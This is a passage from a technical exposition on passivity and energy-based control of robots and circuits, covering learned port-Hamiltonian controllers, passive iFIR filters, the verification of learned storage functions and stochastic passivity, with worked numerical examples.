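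Delay has a similar effect. If the damping force arrives 10 ms late, it is more than a quarter of a cycle behind any vibration between 25 and 75 Hz, so it adds energy to the vibration instead of removing it. A slow motor and a digital controller's sampling also delay the force. If a biased velocity sensor reads 0.01 m/s when the machine is still, a virtual spring of 50 N/m keeps stretching and its force grows by 0.5 N every second.

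Finally, the plant itself must be passive. A bare robot arm is passive, but an arm whose factory software runs its own position controller may not be passive at the port the manufacturer makes available. If it isn't, training the learned controller cannot fix the problem.

### Reshaping the energy of a pendulum

Passivity alone does not bring a machine to a target, since a controller that always outputs zero is passive. In energy-balancing control, the designer adds a virtual energy H_a so that the total H_d = H + H_a has its minimum at the target. The input has two parts, β and v. The first does the reshaping, and the energy it supplies to the plant comes out of H_a:

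dH_a/dt = −βᵀy.

Adding this to the plant's inequality gives dH_d/dt ≤ vᵀy. Damping injection, v = −Ky, then makes H_d fall.

Suppose a pendulum has a 1 kg weight on a light 1 m rod and a motor at the pivot. At an angle q from hanging, its potential energy is 9.81(1 − cos q) joules. The controller can make it stand upright by adding the potential H_a = 19.62 cos q. The total potential is then 9.81(1 + cos q), which is 19.62 J when the pendulum hangs and zero when it is upright. The motor torque is β = −dH_a/dq = 19.62 sin q, twice the torque of gravity and in the opposite direction, so the pendulum moves as if gravity pointed upwards. After a nudge from the hanging position, it swings up and the damping brings it to rest at the top. H_a has then fallen by 39.24 J, of which half lifted the weight and half was removed by the damping.

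The controller behaves like a nonlinear spring and a damper attached to the pivot. Its virtual energy never falls below −19.62 J, so the controller is passive by itself, and H_d cannot rise even if the designer used the wrong mass. With a real mass of M kg, the potential is (19.62 − 9.81M) cos q plus a constant. Its minimum is still at the top for any mass below 2 kg, and a heavier pendulum stays hanging.

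An error in the assumed weight matters more when the controller holds the pendulum horizontal. Suppose the controller applies a constant 9.81 N·m to balance gravity, plus a virtual spring of 20 N·m/rad centred on the horizontal. If the weight is 10% heavier than assumed, the extra 0.98 N·m deflects the spring by about 0.05 rad, and the pendulum comes to rest almost 3° too low. The certificate still holds despite this error.

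### The dissipation obstacle

A passive controller cannot hold a plant at some targets. At equilibrium the plant's stored energy is constant, so the power entering through its port must equal the power it dissipates. If the plant dissipates power at the target, the controller must supply that power indefinitely, but a passive controller can supply only a finite amount of energy.

In *Putting Energy Back in Control*, Ortega, van der Schaft and colleagues (2001) looked for such obstacles outside mechanical systems. Koopman and Jeltsema (2012) work through one of their circuits in *Casimir-Based Control Beyond the Dissipation Obstacle*. A controlled voltage source feeds a coil, followed by a capacitor with a resistor r across it. If r is 5 Ω, holding 10 V across it takes a current of 2 A, or 20 W. A passive controller that starts with 1,000 J of stored energy can do this for at most 50 seconds.

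Mathematically, the obstacle is the condition R∇H_a = 0, which means that the added energy cannot depend on any coordinate directly subject to dissipation. In the circuit, that coordinate is the capacitor's charge, which the designer needs to control. Borja and Ortega point out that the obstacle does not affect robots that hold a position, because friction dissipates no energy when the robot is still.

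The remedy for the circuit is almost embarrassingly simple: connect a constant 10 V source. Koopman and Jeltsema show that the deviations from the target then obey port-Hamiltonian equations with their own energy function,

H_d = (φ − Lu\*/r)²/(2L) + (Q − Cu\*)²/(2C),

where u\* is the chosen voltage, φ the coil's magnetic flux, Q the charge, L the inductance and C the capacitance. H_d falls at the rate (Q/C − u\*)²/r, so the circuit settles at 10 V. The source is not passive, and in their formulation it is a controller with negative dissipation. The loop is stable all the same, but the proof now depends on the equations of this particular circuit.

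There are other ways around the obstacle. *Alternative passive maps in the Brayton-Moser framework* (2018) describes storage functions based on power. Power stays constant at such an operating point, while the supplied energy grows without limit. Borja and Ortega describe interconnection and damping assignment, which reshapes J and R as well as H. This method requires solving partial differential equations that have no known general method of solution, and some researchers have trained neural networks to solve them.

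The same obstacle affects a machine that must keep moving against friction. Here designers usually bring in the missing power through the reference signal. If the controller receives the error r − y, where r is now the desired velocity, and its output u drives the plant, adding the two energy balances gives

d(H + H_c)/dt ≤ rᵀu.

The reference is therefore a separate port, through which the software that generates it can supply any amount of energy. The robot is passive towards everything it touches when r = 0, but a moving reference lets it keep doing work on an object for as long as the reference keeps moving.

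### Learning the model and the controller in turns

Kamboj, Dey and Srivastava (2026), in *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control*, train a port-Hamiltonian model and an energy-balancing controller together. They begin by applying constant inputs between −2 and 2 to the plant and fitting a model to the recordings. Training then alternates between two steps:

- With the controller frozen, they refit the model to a mixture of constant-input recordings and new trajectories that the current controller produced.
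- With the model frozen, they simulate the controller on it from many starting states, and adjust the added potential V\* and the damping gain K to reduce a cost that combines distance from the target with control effort.

The new trajectories make the model more accurate in the states the controller visits. Training everything on one combined loss would be simpler, but the control objective could then distort the model towards dynamics that are easy to control. The damping gain may vary with time, position and velocity, but the network's output layer keeps it positive, so the damping always removes energy from the learned system. A further penalty applies wherever the learned H_d falls more slowly than ρ|z − z_d|², where z is the state, z_d the target and ρ a small constant.

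All the tests are simulations of pendulums. A model trained on recordings only 0.15 s long predicted the planar pendulum's motion accurately for 3 s. The resulting controller swung the pendulum upright from a wide range of starting states when simulated with the true dynamics. On a pendulum with a torsion spring, the mean control effort was 4.03, against 7.10 for a proportional-derivative controller that cancels gravity and the spring. On a two-joint version, it was 32.62, against 43.04 for a standard energy-balancing controller. Kamboj and colleagues tuned both baselines on the same objective. The learned controller stopped slightly further from the target than the baseline in both cases. They attribute this in the one-joint case to a flatter energy landscape.

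The savings of 43% and 24% come largely from using gravity and the spring forces. Both baselines have fixed gains, and they waste torque by cancelling these forces and then imposing their own quadratic potential. The comparison therefore favours flexible energy shaping over rigid energy shaping, but it does not measure the effect of requiring passivity.

Kamboj and colleagues also claim stability for the true system when the model is only approximate. Their theorem assumes that, throughout some region:

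- the learned and true rates of change differ by at most ε for every admissible input, with similar bounds on the errors in the input and damping matrices;
- the gradients of the learned energy and the added potential are bounded, and the same added potential acts on the model and the plant;
- the learned loop dissipates at least ρ|z − z_d|² − ε_diss.

The target must also be a strict local minimum of the true H_d. Then, near the target,

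dH_d/dt ≤ −ρ|z − z_d|² + ξ + ε_diss,

where ξ shrinks to zero with the model errors. Trajectories move into the smallest energy level set that contains a ball of radius √((ξ + ε_diss)/ρ) around the target, and stay there. In the experiments ρ was 0.001, so a combined residual of just 0.001 gives a radius of 1, or nearly 60° if the whole deviation is in the angle. The paper does not calculate the residual for any of the pendulums.

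The dissipation assumption causes a deeper problem, because a pendulum dissipates nothing at the instant it is still, even far from its target. At a resting state a distance D from the target, the assumption becomes 0 ≥ ρD² − ε_diss, so ε_diss is at least ρD² and the guaranteed radius is at least D. The ball therefore contains every resting state in the region, and the theorem does not show that the pendulum gets closer to upright than the farthest of them. A useful convergence proof would need the argument used for the mass and spring, that a machine cannot remain still where the forces on it do not balance.

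The interconnection theorem is a better basis for a safety guarantee if the designer knows how the motors act on the joints and measures the velocities directly. The controller is then a virtual spring with potential V\* and a damper K. The network's architecture keeps V\* bounded, so the controller is passive however wrong the model is. Model errors can move the resting point, as they did for the heavy pendulum, but they cannot make the energy grow. The published control law does not quite have this property because it also uses the learned input and mass matrices.

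### Filters learned from a robot's own data

Zhang, Wang and Forni (2026), in *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics*, do without a plant model altogether and test the result on hardware. Their controller computes its output from the present and past velocity errors e:

u(t) = Σ H_k e(t − k) + T_s Γ Σ e(t − k).

The first sum is a finite impulse response (FIR) filter, a weighted sum of recent errors. It replaces the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. In the single-joint tests, the filter covers 500 samples at 200 Hz, or 2.5 seconds. The second sum covers all past errors and acts as a spring of stiffness Γ. T_s is the sampling interval.

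To train the controller, the researchers specify how the controlled robot should respond to a velocity command. They then move the robot for a few minutes and record its torques and velocities. For each recorded velocity, they calculate the command that would have produced it if the robot already responded as desired. The difference between that command and the recorded velocity is a "virtual" error signal, and they choose the weights that best reproduce the recorded torques from it.

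The fit alone does not ensure stability, so the optimisation includes constraints. Γ must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, and the real part of the filter's response must not be negative at any frequency, the same test applied to the robot that failed against stiff springs. A computer can check only a finite number of frequencies, so the constraint includes a margin, and the weights must decay with age to limit how much the response can change between the checked points. The optimisation remains convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Unlike a port-Hamiltonian network, the filter is passive only for weights that satisfy the constraints.

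The tests used a Franka Research 3 arm. In one set, the last joint swung a flexible wooden strip. In the other, the controller set the velocity of the arm's hand in three directions. It converted a force at the hand into joint torques using the transpose of the matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocity, so the product of force and velocity at the port was still power. The baseline was a passive PID controller fitted to the same data. The error below is the root-mean-square deviation from the desired response, divided by the root-mean-square of that response.

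| Test | PID | iFIR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm strip | 0.156 | 0.092 | 41.0% |
| 57 cm strip, no retraining | 0.146 | 0.105 | 28.1% |
| 57 cm strip, retrained | 0.093 | 0.096 | −3.2% |
| 100 cm strip, more demanding response | 0.287 | 0.190 | 33.8% |
| Hand, one controller per direction | 0.113 | 0.091 | 19.7% |
| Hand, directions controlled jointly | 0.119 | 0.096 | 19.2% |
| Hand, jointly, more demanding response | 0.660 | 0.169 | 74.5% |

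The hand results are for a trapezoidal velocity profile, typical of point-to-point movements. The filter helps most where the desired response is hardest to achieve. For the short strip, whose dynamics are simpler, three well-tuned gains were enough.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the filter without the passivity constraints for the more demanding strip test. In most trials it was unstable, and the oscillations grew until the robot's velocity limits stopped it. This is evidence from hardware that the constraint prevents failures. The guarantee still requires the robot's friction to remove more energy than sampling adds. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does because the control rate is high, but they do not calculate the margin. They also acknowledge that a linear filter cannot easily handle the nonlinear dynamics of an arm. When they moved the hand away from the training position, both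 controllers became less accurate, and the PID controller visibly oscillated.

### Controllers for networks of machines

With many machines, each local controller may have access only to its neighbours' measurements. *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control* (Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) builds this restriction into a port-Hamiltonian controller by setting the entries for missing connections in its input matrix G to zero. The controller's interconnection matrix J is skew-symmetric, its energy function H_c can be a neural network, and its damping matrix is αI plus a learned positive diagonal matrix.

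They choose α to guarantee more than passivity. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. The controller's output is u = Gᵀ∇H_c, so |u|² is at most λ|∇H_c|². Setting α = ελ makes the dissipation at least ε|u|², and hence

dH_c/dt ≤ uᵀy − ε|u|².

The controller is output strictly passive for all values of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without constraints. Its gain from y to u is at most 1/ε, which also helps with plants that are not passive, because a loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below 1. For example, a controller with ε = 2 has a gain of at most 0.5, so the loop is stable with any plant whose gain is below 2. However, a larger ε forces the controller to respond more weakly.

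The form requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate use a discrete-gradient method to keep the controller passive when it runs in discrete time on a computer.

In simulation, six wheeled robots learned to reach a common forward speed while keeping their centres more than 0.5 m apart. The spacing came from a penalty in the training loss, so the certificate does not guarantee it. The controllers' energy functions H_c also varied with time during the manoeuvre. This variation can itself add energy, so the passivity proof applies only after the weights stop changing.

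The other simulation was a direct-current microgrid of six generating units, which had to share the load in set proportions and keep the weighted average voltage at 50 V. It met both goals from ten random starting states. The loads draw about 672 W in total, so the dissipation obstacle rules out this target for a passive controller unless a reference or some other external signal brings in the power. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate state that they did not aim to outperform existing microgrid controllers, and they report no comparison.

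### The price in performance

A passive controller of any size is incapable of some useful behaviours. It cannot cancel friction to make a heavy arm feel light, because that requires an active force such as the motor's F = 6v, and it cannot power a long walk.

A passive controller also cannot use integral action, the standard fix for a steady position error. Adding torque in proportion to the accumulated error would bring the horizontal pendulum that rests 3° too low to its target. But with a damping gain of 4 N·m·s/rad and an integral gain of 50 N·m/(rad·s), the real part of the controller's response is 4 − 50/ω², which is negative below about 3.5 rad/s. The controller would supply energy to oscillations slower than this, as Hogan's machine did when it picked up a heavy object. Making the virtual spring ten times stiffer keeps the controller passive and reduces the error to about 0.3°, but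 the arm then presses harder on anything in its way.

Little is known about how much restricting a controller to passive behaviour reduces its performance in practice. Measuring this would require comparing restricted and unrestricted versions of the same controller on a task where both are stable. The iFIR experiments come closest, but they provide no error figure for the unrestricted filter because it was usually unstable. Their gains over PID, like the savings in the pendulum study, come from comparing a flexible controller with a simpler one. The iFIR experiments do show that a passive controller need not be crude, since a richer filter that was still passive cut the error by up to three quarters.

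Part of this drawback is avoidable, because the loop can be passive even if the controller is not. Like the motor with F = 3v, a controller can cancel some of a joint's friction, provided the joint always has at least as much friction as the controller cancels.

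## A storage function learned from data and checked afterwards

The certificates so far started from a known energy function or from equations with energy built into their form. When neither is available, an engineer can train a network to produce a candidate storage function, but the candidate may violate the dissipation inequality. Some networks need no check because constraints on their weights guarantee the inequality. Luong and Moon (2026) train a recurrent model of this kind in *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems*. Without such constraints, the certificate comes entirely from checking the candidate after training.

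### Learning the supply rate as well

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, take a plant with known equations, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and train networks for both the storage function H and the supply rate. A supply rate is whatever stands on the right of the inequality. For passivity it is the power yᵀu. Here it is

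s(x, u) = xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀWu,

where the matrices Q, S and W may depend on the state and W is positive definite. The networks must satisfy dH/dt ≤ s(x, u) for every state and input in a chosen region.

The controller follows from the supply rate. For a given state, the input that makes s smallest is u = −W⁻¹Sᵀx, and substituting it gives

dH/dt ≤ −xᵀΔx, with Δ = SW⁻¹Sᵀ − Q.

If Δ is positive definite, H falls everywhere except at the target, which makes it a Lyapunov function for the plant and controller together.

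The plant ẋ = x + u is unstable, and without control its state grows by a factor of 2.7 each second. If H = 3x², then H changes at the rate 6x² + 6xu. The supply rate 6x² + 6xu + u² exceeds this by u², so the inequality holds for every x and u. With the controller u = −3x, Δ is 3 and the state decays to zero.

The plant satisfies the inequality only because the term 6x² counts as supply even when the input is zero. A learned supply rate therefore need not be power at a port. The result proves that the controlled plant is stable by itself, but the interconnection theorem gives no guarantee about contact with an unknown object.

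The stability theorem assumes that the inequality holds and Δ is positive definite throughout the region, not just at the training samples. It also assumes that the equations are exact. As with a learned model, the proof still holds with a model error δ only where xᵀΔx is larger than ∇Hᵀδ. In the example, it holds for errors smaller than half of |x|. The conclusion is also local, because a trajectory could leave the region unless it starts inside a level set of H that lies entirely within it.

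### Turning the conditions into a loss

Checking the inequality at sampled states and inputs is awkward, because nobody knows how large the controller's commands will be until training has finished. Wang and colleagues remove the input from the problem. At a fixed state, the gap s − dH/dt is a quadratic function of u that curves upwards, so it has a lowest value:

xᵀQx − ∇Hᵀf − cᵀW⁻¹c, with c = Sᵀx − ½gᵀ∇H.

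If this number is non-negative, the inequality holds at that state for inputs of any size. The researchers write the same condition as a matrix that must be positive semidefinite and penalise its most negative eigenvalue.

Other terms in the loss keep H between two multiples of |x|² and keep Δ and W positive definite. Each term averages the violations over the sampled states. An optional term brings the cost that the controller implicitly minimises closer to |x|² + |u|². During training, a gradient search looks for states with large violations and adds them to the samples. This cycle repeats until the solver dReal finds no violation.

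The table gives the accumulated cost |x|² + |u|² in simulation, averaged over 30 random starts. The baselines are a controller trained together with a Lyapunov function and one trained directly on simulated trajectories, which has no stability guarantee.

| Controller | Circuit | Pendulum | Pendulum, controller with memory | Flexible rod on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Lyapunov function | – | 119.7 | 125.7 | 3,191 |
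| Learned dissipativity | 34.4 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 413 |
| Learned dissipativity, shaped cost | 19.5 | 37.8 | 15.1 | 361 |
| Trained on trajectories | 15.0 | 38.8 | 13.7 | 284 |

The circuit is linear, so the LQR's cost of 19.5 is the lowest a stabilising controller can achieve. The trajectory-trained controller has a lower cost, but Wang and colleagues report that it fails to stabilise the circuit, and its cost covers only trajectories of limited length. The large advantage over the Lyapunov baseline is less surprising, since that baseline was not designed to minimise the cost.

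These are small problems. The networks have one hidden layer of 8 to 32 neurons. The rod has four states, and its region extends only 0.1 from the target in each coordinate, so its volume is one ten-thousandth that of a box extending 1 from the target in each coordinate.

### Why a small training loss is not a certificate

A training loss weights states by how often the sampler draws them, but a machine may return to the same few states repeatedly. Suppose the 2 kg mass on its 50 N/m spring has no damper, so the stored energy is H = v² + 25q². A learned controller applies no force except within 1 mm of the spring's rest position, where it pushes with 1 N in the direction of motion. The claim is that dH/dt ≤ 0 for the mass and controller together.

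In the box |q| ≤ 1 m, |v| ≤ 5 m/s, the claim fails in a strip covering 0.1% of the area, and the average violation is 0.0025 W. A thousand random samples have a 37% chance of missing the strip, in which case the loss is zero. But the mass crosses the strip twice in every 1.26 s cycle and gains 0.002 J each time. If it starts with 1 J, it has about 12.5 J after an hour, and its top speed has risen from 1 m/s to 3.5 m/s.

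Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, warn that uniform sampling "may miss thin violation regions", and they too search for counterexamples by following gradients. Gradient search usually finds more violations than random sampling, but it would not help here because dH/dt is zero everywhere outside the strip, so there is no gradient to follow.

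### Sampling with a Lipschitz margin

Samples can prove the inequality if something limits how much it changes between them. Let h(x) be dH/dt minus the supply rate, so that h must never be positive. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that h changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, then everywhere in the region

h(x) ≤ (largest value of h on the grid) + Lτ.

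The inequality therefore holds throughout if every grid point satisfies it with a margin of at least Lτ. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) proves this for contraction metrics, which certify that neighbouring trajectories converge, and the same argument applies to a storage function. The computer must also round every result in the conservative direction.

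The difficulty is the number of points. A box of side 2 with points spaced 0.05 apart needs 40 points along each axis, each at the centre of its own cell.

| Number of states | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 million | 2.6 seconds |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹² | 76 days |
| 14 | 2.7 × 10²² | 850 million years |

A seven-joint arm has 14 states: seven angles and seven velocities. Removing the input from the inequality avoids sampling the seven torques as well, which would multiply the number of sample points by another 1.6 × 10¹¹. The required margin also grows with dimension, because the corners of a cell lie further from its centre. With L = 10, the margin is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.71 in eight.

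Random sampling scales no better. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a bound whose error shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples in four dimensions and 1,024 times as many in eight. Because the samples are random, the guarantee also holds only with high probability.

The proof also depends on a valid L. When the equations and network weights are known, engineers can calculate an upper bound, though it may be too large to be useful. Otherwise they often estimate L from data. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which certifies that a state stays within an allowed set, describes sampling many pairs of states and taking the steepest change found between any pair. This gives a lower bound on L, but the proof needs an upper bound. *From Dissipativity Property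 to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) finds storage functions for subsystems with unknown equations and also estimates the constants from data.

In the mass-and-spring example, estimating L from pairs of samples that all miss the strip gives 0, so the false claim passes. If the force rises from 0 to 1 N over 0.1 mm, the true L is at least 10,000, and a grid with a spacing of 0.05 would need a margin of over 350 W. Using the correct L would therefore have prevented the false certificate.

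At the target, dH/dt and the supply rate are both zero, which leaves no margin, so a grid can only certify states outside some small neighbourhood of the target. The states inside need a separate argument. *Local Dissipativity Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows that if the linearised equations have a quadratic storage function, its method finds one that is valid in a small ball around the equilibrium.

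### Exact solvers

A satisfiability solver such as dReal searches for a state that violates the inequality. It calculates bounds on the expression over a whole box of states, discards the box if the bounds rule out a violation, and otherwise splits it and tries again. Where the inequality holds by a wide margin, one large box can replace millions of grid points. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

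If dReal reports no violation, it has proved that the storage function meets the conditions at every state in the region. It can still reject a valid storage function, because a violation it reports may exist only after the conditions are relaxed by a set tolerance, which was 10⁻³ in Wang and colleagues' tests.

When the equations, H and the supply rate are all polynomials, sum-of-squares methods avoid dividing up the region by searching for a way to write the gap s − dH/dt as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative anywhere. The gap of u² in the unstable example is already in this form. A failed search does not show that the gap is negative somewhere, since some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Wang and colleagues also point out that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. A network with tanh units is not a polynomial, so these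 methods do not apply to it directly.

Junnarkar and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a neural network's output over a box of inputs and splits the box where the bounds are too loose. They test their method on a simulated pendulum with a torque disturbance. The program searches five dimensions, two for the pendulum's states, two for the controller's states and one for the disturbance. The baseline replaces each nonlinear function with simple bounds and solves linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), a standard kind of convex problem.

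| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Training (min) | Verification (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | – | 0.03 |
| Same controller and storage function, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | – | 9 |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 3 | 33 |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 6 | 26 |

The better verifier alone gives an area 51 times the baseline, and training enlarges that by about half, to a final 78 times. In a second experiment, where the motor's torque may differ from the command by up to 25%, verifying the trained pair took 96 minutes.

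After training, the gradient search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier certified 12.5 of it. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to loose bounds, which is plausible, but a violation that the search missed could also explain it.

The supply rate in the first experiment limits the pendulum's response to 100 times the disturbance. The disturbance can reach 0.075 N·m, so the limit allows a long-run root-mean-square response of 7.5 in combined radians and radians per second, which hardly restricts the pendulum. The result that the state cannot leave the certified region is more useful.

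Even this proof has gaps. The verifier skips a neighbourhood of the target with a radius of about 0.03. It also checks only a box meant to contain the whole certified region, but the researchers find that box by sampling and then enlarge it slightly, so part of the region could lie outside it and go unchecked. Finally, the proof covers an explicit Euler approximation with a 10 ms step, not the pendulum's continuous motion.

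### Tests from recorded inputs and outputs

Grids and solvers both need equations for the plant, so proofs that use them are subject to model error. For linear systems, a recording of the plant can replace the equations, thanks to a 2005 result known as Willems' fundamental lemma. If the inputs can steer the system to any state and the recorded input varied enough, then every possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of segments of the recording.

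*Towards Passivity-informed Data-driven Predictive Control* (Pan, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for passivity, which it traces to a 2019 paper by Romer, Berberich, Köhler and Allgöwer. For each weighted sum that starts from rest, the energy supplied is a quadratic function of the weights, with a matrix M that can be computed from the recording. The system is passive over that length of time exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue.

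To calculate the energy correctly from samples, the experimenter holds the input constant during each interval and records the average output over that interval, not its value at one instant. The energy tank for a sampled policy used the same method, with distance moved giving the average velocity multiplied by time.

To be varied enough for trajectories of L samples from a system with n states, the input must be persistently exciting of order L + n. This means that if each overlapping stretch of L + n input samples becomes a column in a table, no row is a linear combination of the others. Pan and colleagues simulated a motor with four states and one active input. For trajectories of 402 samples, they needed a recording of at least 811 samples and used 1,000, or 50 seconds.

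A finite test cannot rule out a later release of energy. Suppose a device's output is y_k = u_k − 3u_{k−400}. Starting from rest, its output equals its input for the first 400 steps, so it absorbs energy and passes any test of that length. With a constant input of 1, it then returns two units of energy per step. By step 600 it has returned all the energy it absorbed, and after that it supplies energy without limit. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review, notes that further conditions are needed before passing such a test implies that a storage function exists.

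van Waarde, Coulson and Padoan (2026), in *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates*, provide such conditions for noise-free recordings. They assume a known limit on the lag, the number of past samples that determine the current state. If the recording passes a rank test and a certain LMI has a solution, the system is dissipative for all time, and the solution supplies a storage function built from recent inputs and outputs.

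For passivity, they also prove that these conditions are necessary, and that any recording able to certify it must contain enough information to identify the system uniquely. For example, if the experimenter never applies an input to the second port of a two-port device, the recording is equally consistent with a device that supplies energy there. The direct test avoids fitting a model but requires no less information.

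### Noise in the recording

Measurement noise can make an eigenvalue of M negative even when the system is passive, and it can also hide a small violation of passivity. Pan and colleagues use M to plan energy-efficient braking. They assume that the motor is passive, so they treat negative eigenvalues as errors and penalise motions that depend on them. With 1% noise, this reduced violations of the current limit to an average of 0.25 per 100 steps, compared with 1.94 for the best standard correction, although that correction braked somewhat more effectively. They leave a proof for noisy data to future work.

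Passivity can be proved from noisy data if the noise has a known bound. The method is to look for one storage function that works for every linear system that could have produced the recording. Suppose a device's velocity is d times the applied force, so it is passive if d is not negative. The true value of d is 0.05, and the velocity reading may be off by up to 0.1 m/s. If a force of 1 N gives a reading of 0.05 m/s, d could be between −0.05 and 0.15, so the test is inconclusive. If 10 N gives a reading of 0.5 m/s, d is between 0.04 and 0.06, so the device must be passive.

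*A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a common storage function to exist, using recorded inputs, states and outputs and a bound on the size of the whole noise matrix. *Synthesis of Dissipative Systems Using Input-State Data* (2025) gives LMI conditions under which noisy data suffice to design a controller that makes the closed loop dissipative. *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H₂ Performance* (2026) designs controllers from noisy input and output data, without state measurements. The experimenter can check its condition on the richness of the data during the experiment, and so knows when to stop recording.

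The noise bound is still an assumption. If the experimenter sets it too low, the true system may fall outside the set being tested. If the bound is too high, the set includes systems that are not passive, and the test fails. Gaussian noise, which Pan and colleagues simulate, has no maximum, so any fixed bound holds only with some probability.

These tests do not apply to a loop that contains a neural network, because a weighted sum of a nonlinear system's trajectories is generally not one of its trajectories. They are more useful for checking the plant before anyone connects a learned controller. If a robot behaves linearly, engineers can use a recording at its port to test whether it is passive there with the factory software running, without access to that software.

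## An oscillator driven by noise

The tests on recorded data treated noise as an error in the measurements. Noise can also act on the machine itself, for example when a motor's torque fluctuates, a floor vibrates, or a controller passes sensor noise on to the actuators. This kind of noise does work on the machine, so the energy balance has to include it.

The usual model is Brownian motion W(t), a random path whose change over any interval of length h has a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance h, independent of everything that happened before. The path is continuous but so jagged that it has no slope anywhere, so its effect on a machine is written in terms of small changes instead of rates:

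dx = b(x, u) dt + σ(x) dW.

Here b, called the drift, contains the ordinary equations of motion, and σ is the strength of the noise. Over a short time h, W typically changes by about √h, which is much larger than h. For example, when h is a millisecond (0.001 seconds), √h is about 0.03.

### The energy that noise adds

Suppose a random force of constant strength s acts on a mass m with momentum p. In a short time h, the momentum rises or falls by about s√h, with equal chances. The kinetic energy p²/(2m) then changes by

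[(p ± s√h)² − p²]/(2m) = ± ps√h/m + s²h/(2m).

The first term averages to zero. The second is positive for both signs, so a push in the direction of motion adds more energy than an equal push against it removes. The noise therefore supplies an average power of s²/(2m), however the mass is moving.

If the motor on the 2 kg mass from the mass-and-spring example has a random error of 1 N, redrawn every millisecond, each error changes the momentum by about 0.001 N·s. Then s² is 0.001 N²·s, and the noise supplies an average of 0.25 mW.

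Itô's formula, named after the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, extends this calculation to any smooth function of the state. For a port-Hamiltonian system with noise added to the state equation, it gives

dH = [yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H + ½Tr(σσᵀ∇²H)] dt + ∇Hᵀσ dW,

where ∇²H is the matrix of second derivatives of H and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The third term in the brackets is the Itô correction. The dW term is random and, under mild conditions, averages to zero.

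J drops out as before, but the Itô correction is positive wherever H curves upwards in the direction of the noise, so skew-symmetric J and positive semidefinite R no longer guarantee passivity, even on average. The dissipation must also cover the correction at every state:

∇HᵀR∇H ≥ ½Tr(σσᵀ∇²H).

### Passivity on every path and on average

With noise, the same machine started in the same state follows a different path each time, so the passivity inequality can have several meanings. Ackermann, Kruse and Tappe (2025), in *Stochastic Passivity in Stochastic Differential Equations*, compare four of them using the stored energy minus the energy supplied so far:

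Z(t) = H(x(t)) − ∫₀ᵗ yᵀu ds.

Passivity means that Z never rises when there is no noise. The definitions for the noisy case are listed below, from most to least demanding for most systems.

- **Pathwise passivity:** Z never rises on any path, apart from a set of paths with total probability zero.
- **Supermartingale property:** at any moment, given everything that has happened so far, the expected future value of Z is at most its present value.
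- **Passivity in expectation:** the mean of Z, calculated from the start, never rises.
- **Local supermartingale property:** the supermartingale property holds for a version of the process that stops at a suitable random time, and these stopping times can be made as late as desired.

The last definition is a technical one, but it is the easiest to check. Let LH(x, u) be the average rate of change of H minus the supplied power. For the port-Hamiltonian system above,

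LH = ½Tr(σσᵀ∇²H) − ∇HᵀR∇H.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the local supermartingale property holds exactly when LH ≤ 0 for every state and input. If H is also bounded below and the absolute value of the power at the port has a finite expected integral over any period, then the full supermartingale property holds, which implies passivity in expectation.

Noise adds another reason to require a lower bound on H, because without one the condition on LH may not control the mean energy. For example, suppose a particle moves in three dimensions under noise alone, with the gravitational energy H = −1/|x|. The Itô correction is zero everywhere except at the origin, which the particle almost surely never reaches, so LH = 0 along its path. Yet if the particle starts at distance 1 and the noise has unit strength in each direction, its mean energy rises from −1 to about −0.68 in one unit of time.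 This is possible because H can fall without limit on rare paths that pass close to the origin.

For linear systems with a quadratic storage function, Ackermann and colleagues show that all three average properties are equivalent to a single matrix inequality, under conditions on the admissible inputs. This inequality is much like the one used for passivity without noise.

### When noise cannot change the energy

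Pathwise passivity is much stronger. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, for a smooth H and continuous coefficients, it holds exactly when

LH ≤ 0 and ∇Hᵀσ = 0

for every state and input. The second condition requires the noise to act along the surfaces of constant energy and never across them.

The proof uses the fact that Z is the sum of its starting value, an ordinary integral of LH and a random integral of ∇Hᵀσ. A path that never rises cannot include Brownian fluctuations, which go up and down in every interval, however short, so the random integral must vanish. For the remaining ordinary integral never to rise, LH must never be positive.

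A mass sliding on a plane provides an example. Let a random force act on it at right angles to its motion, with strength s|p|, while a damper c slows it down. The noise changes the direction of the momentum without pushing forwards or backwards, so ∇Hᵀσ = 0. The Itô correction is not zero, however, because a small step along the tangent to a circle ends slightly outside the circle. Working it out gives

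LH = (|p|²/m)(s²/2 − c/m).

If s² ≤ 2c/m, the mass is pathwise passive. If the noise is stronger than that, the energy grows on every path.

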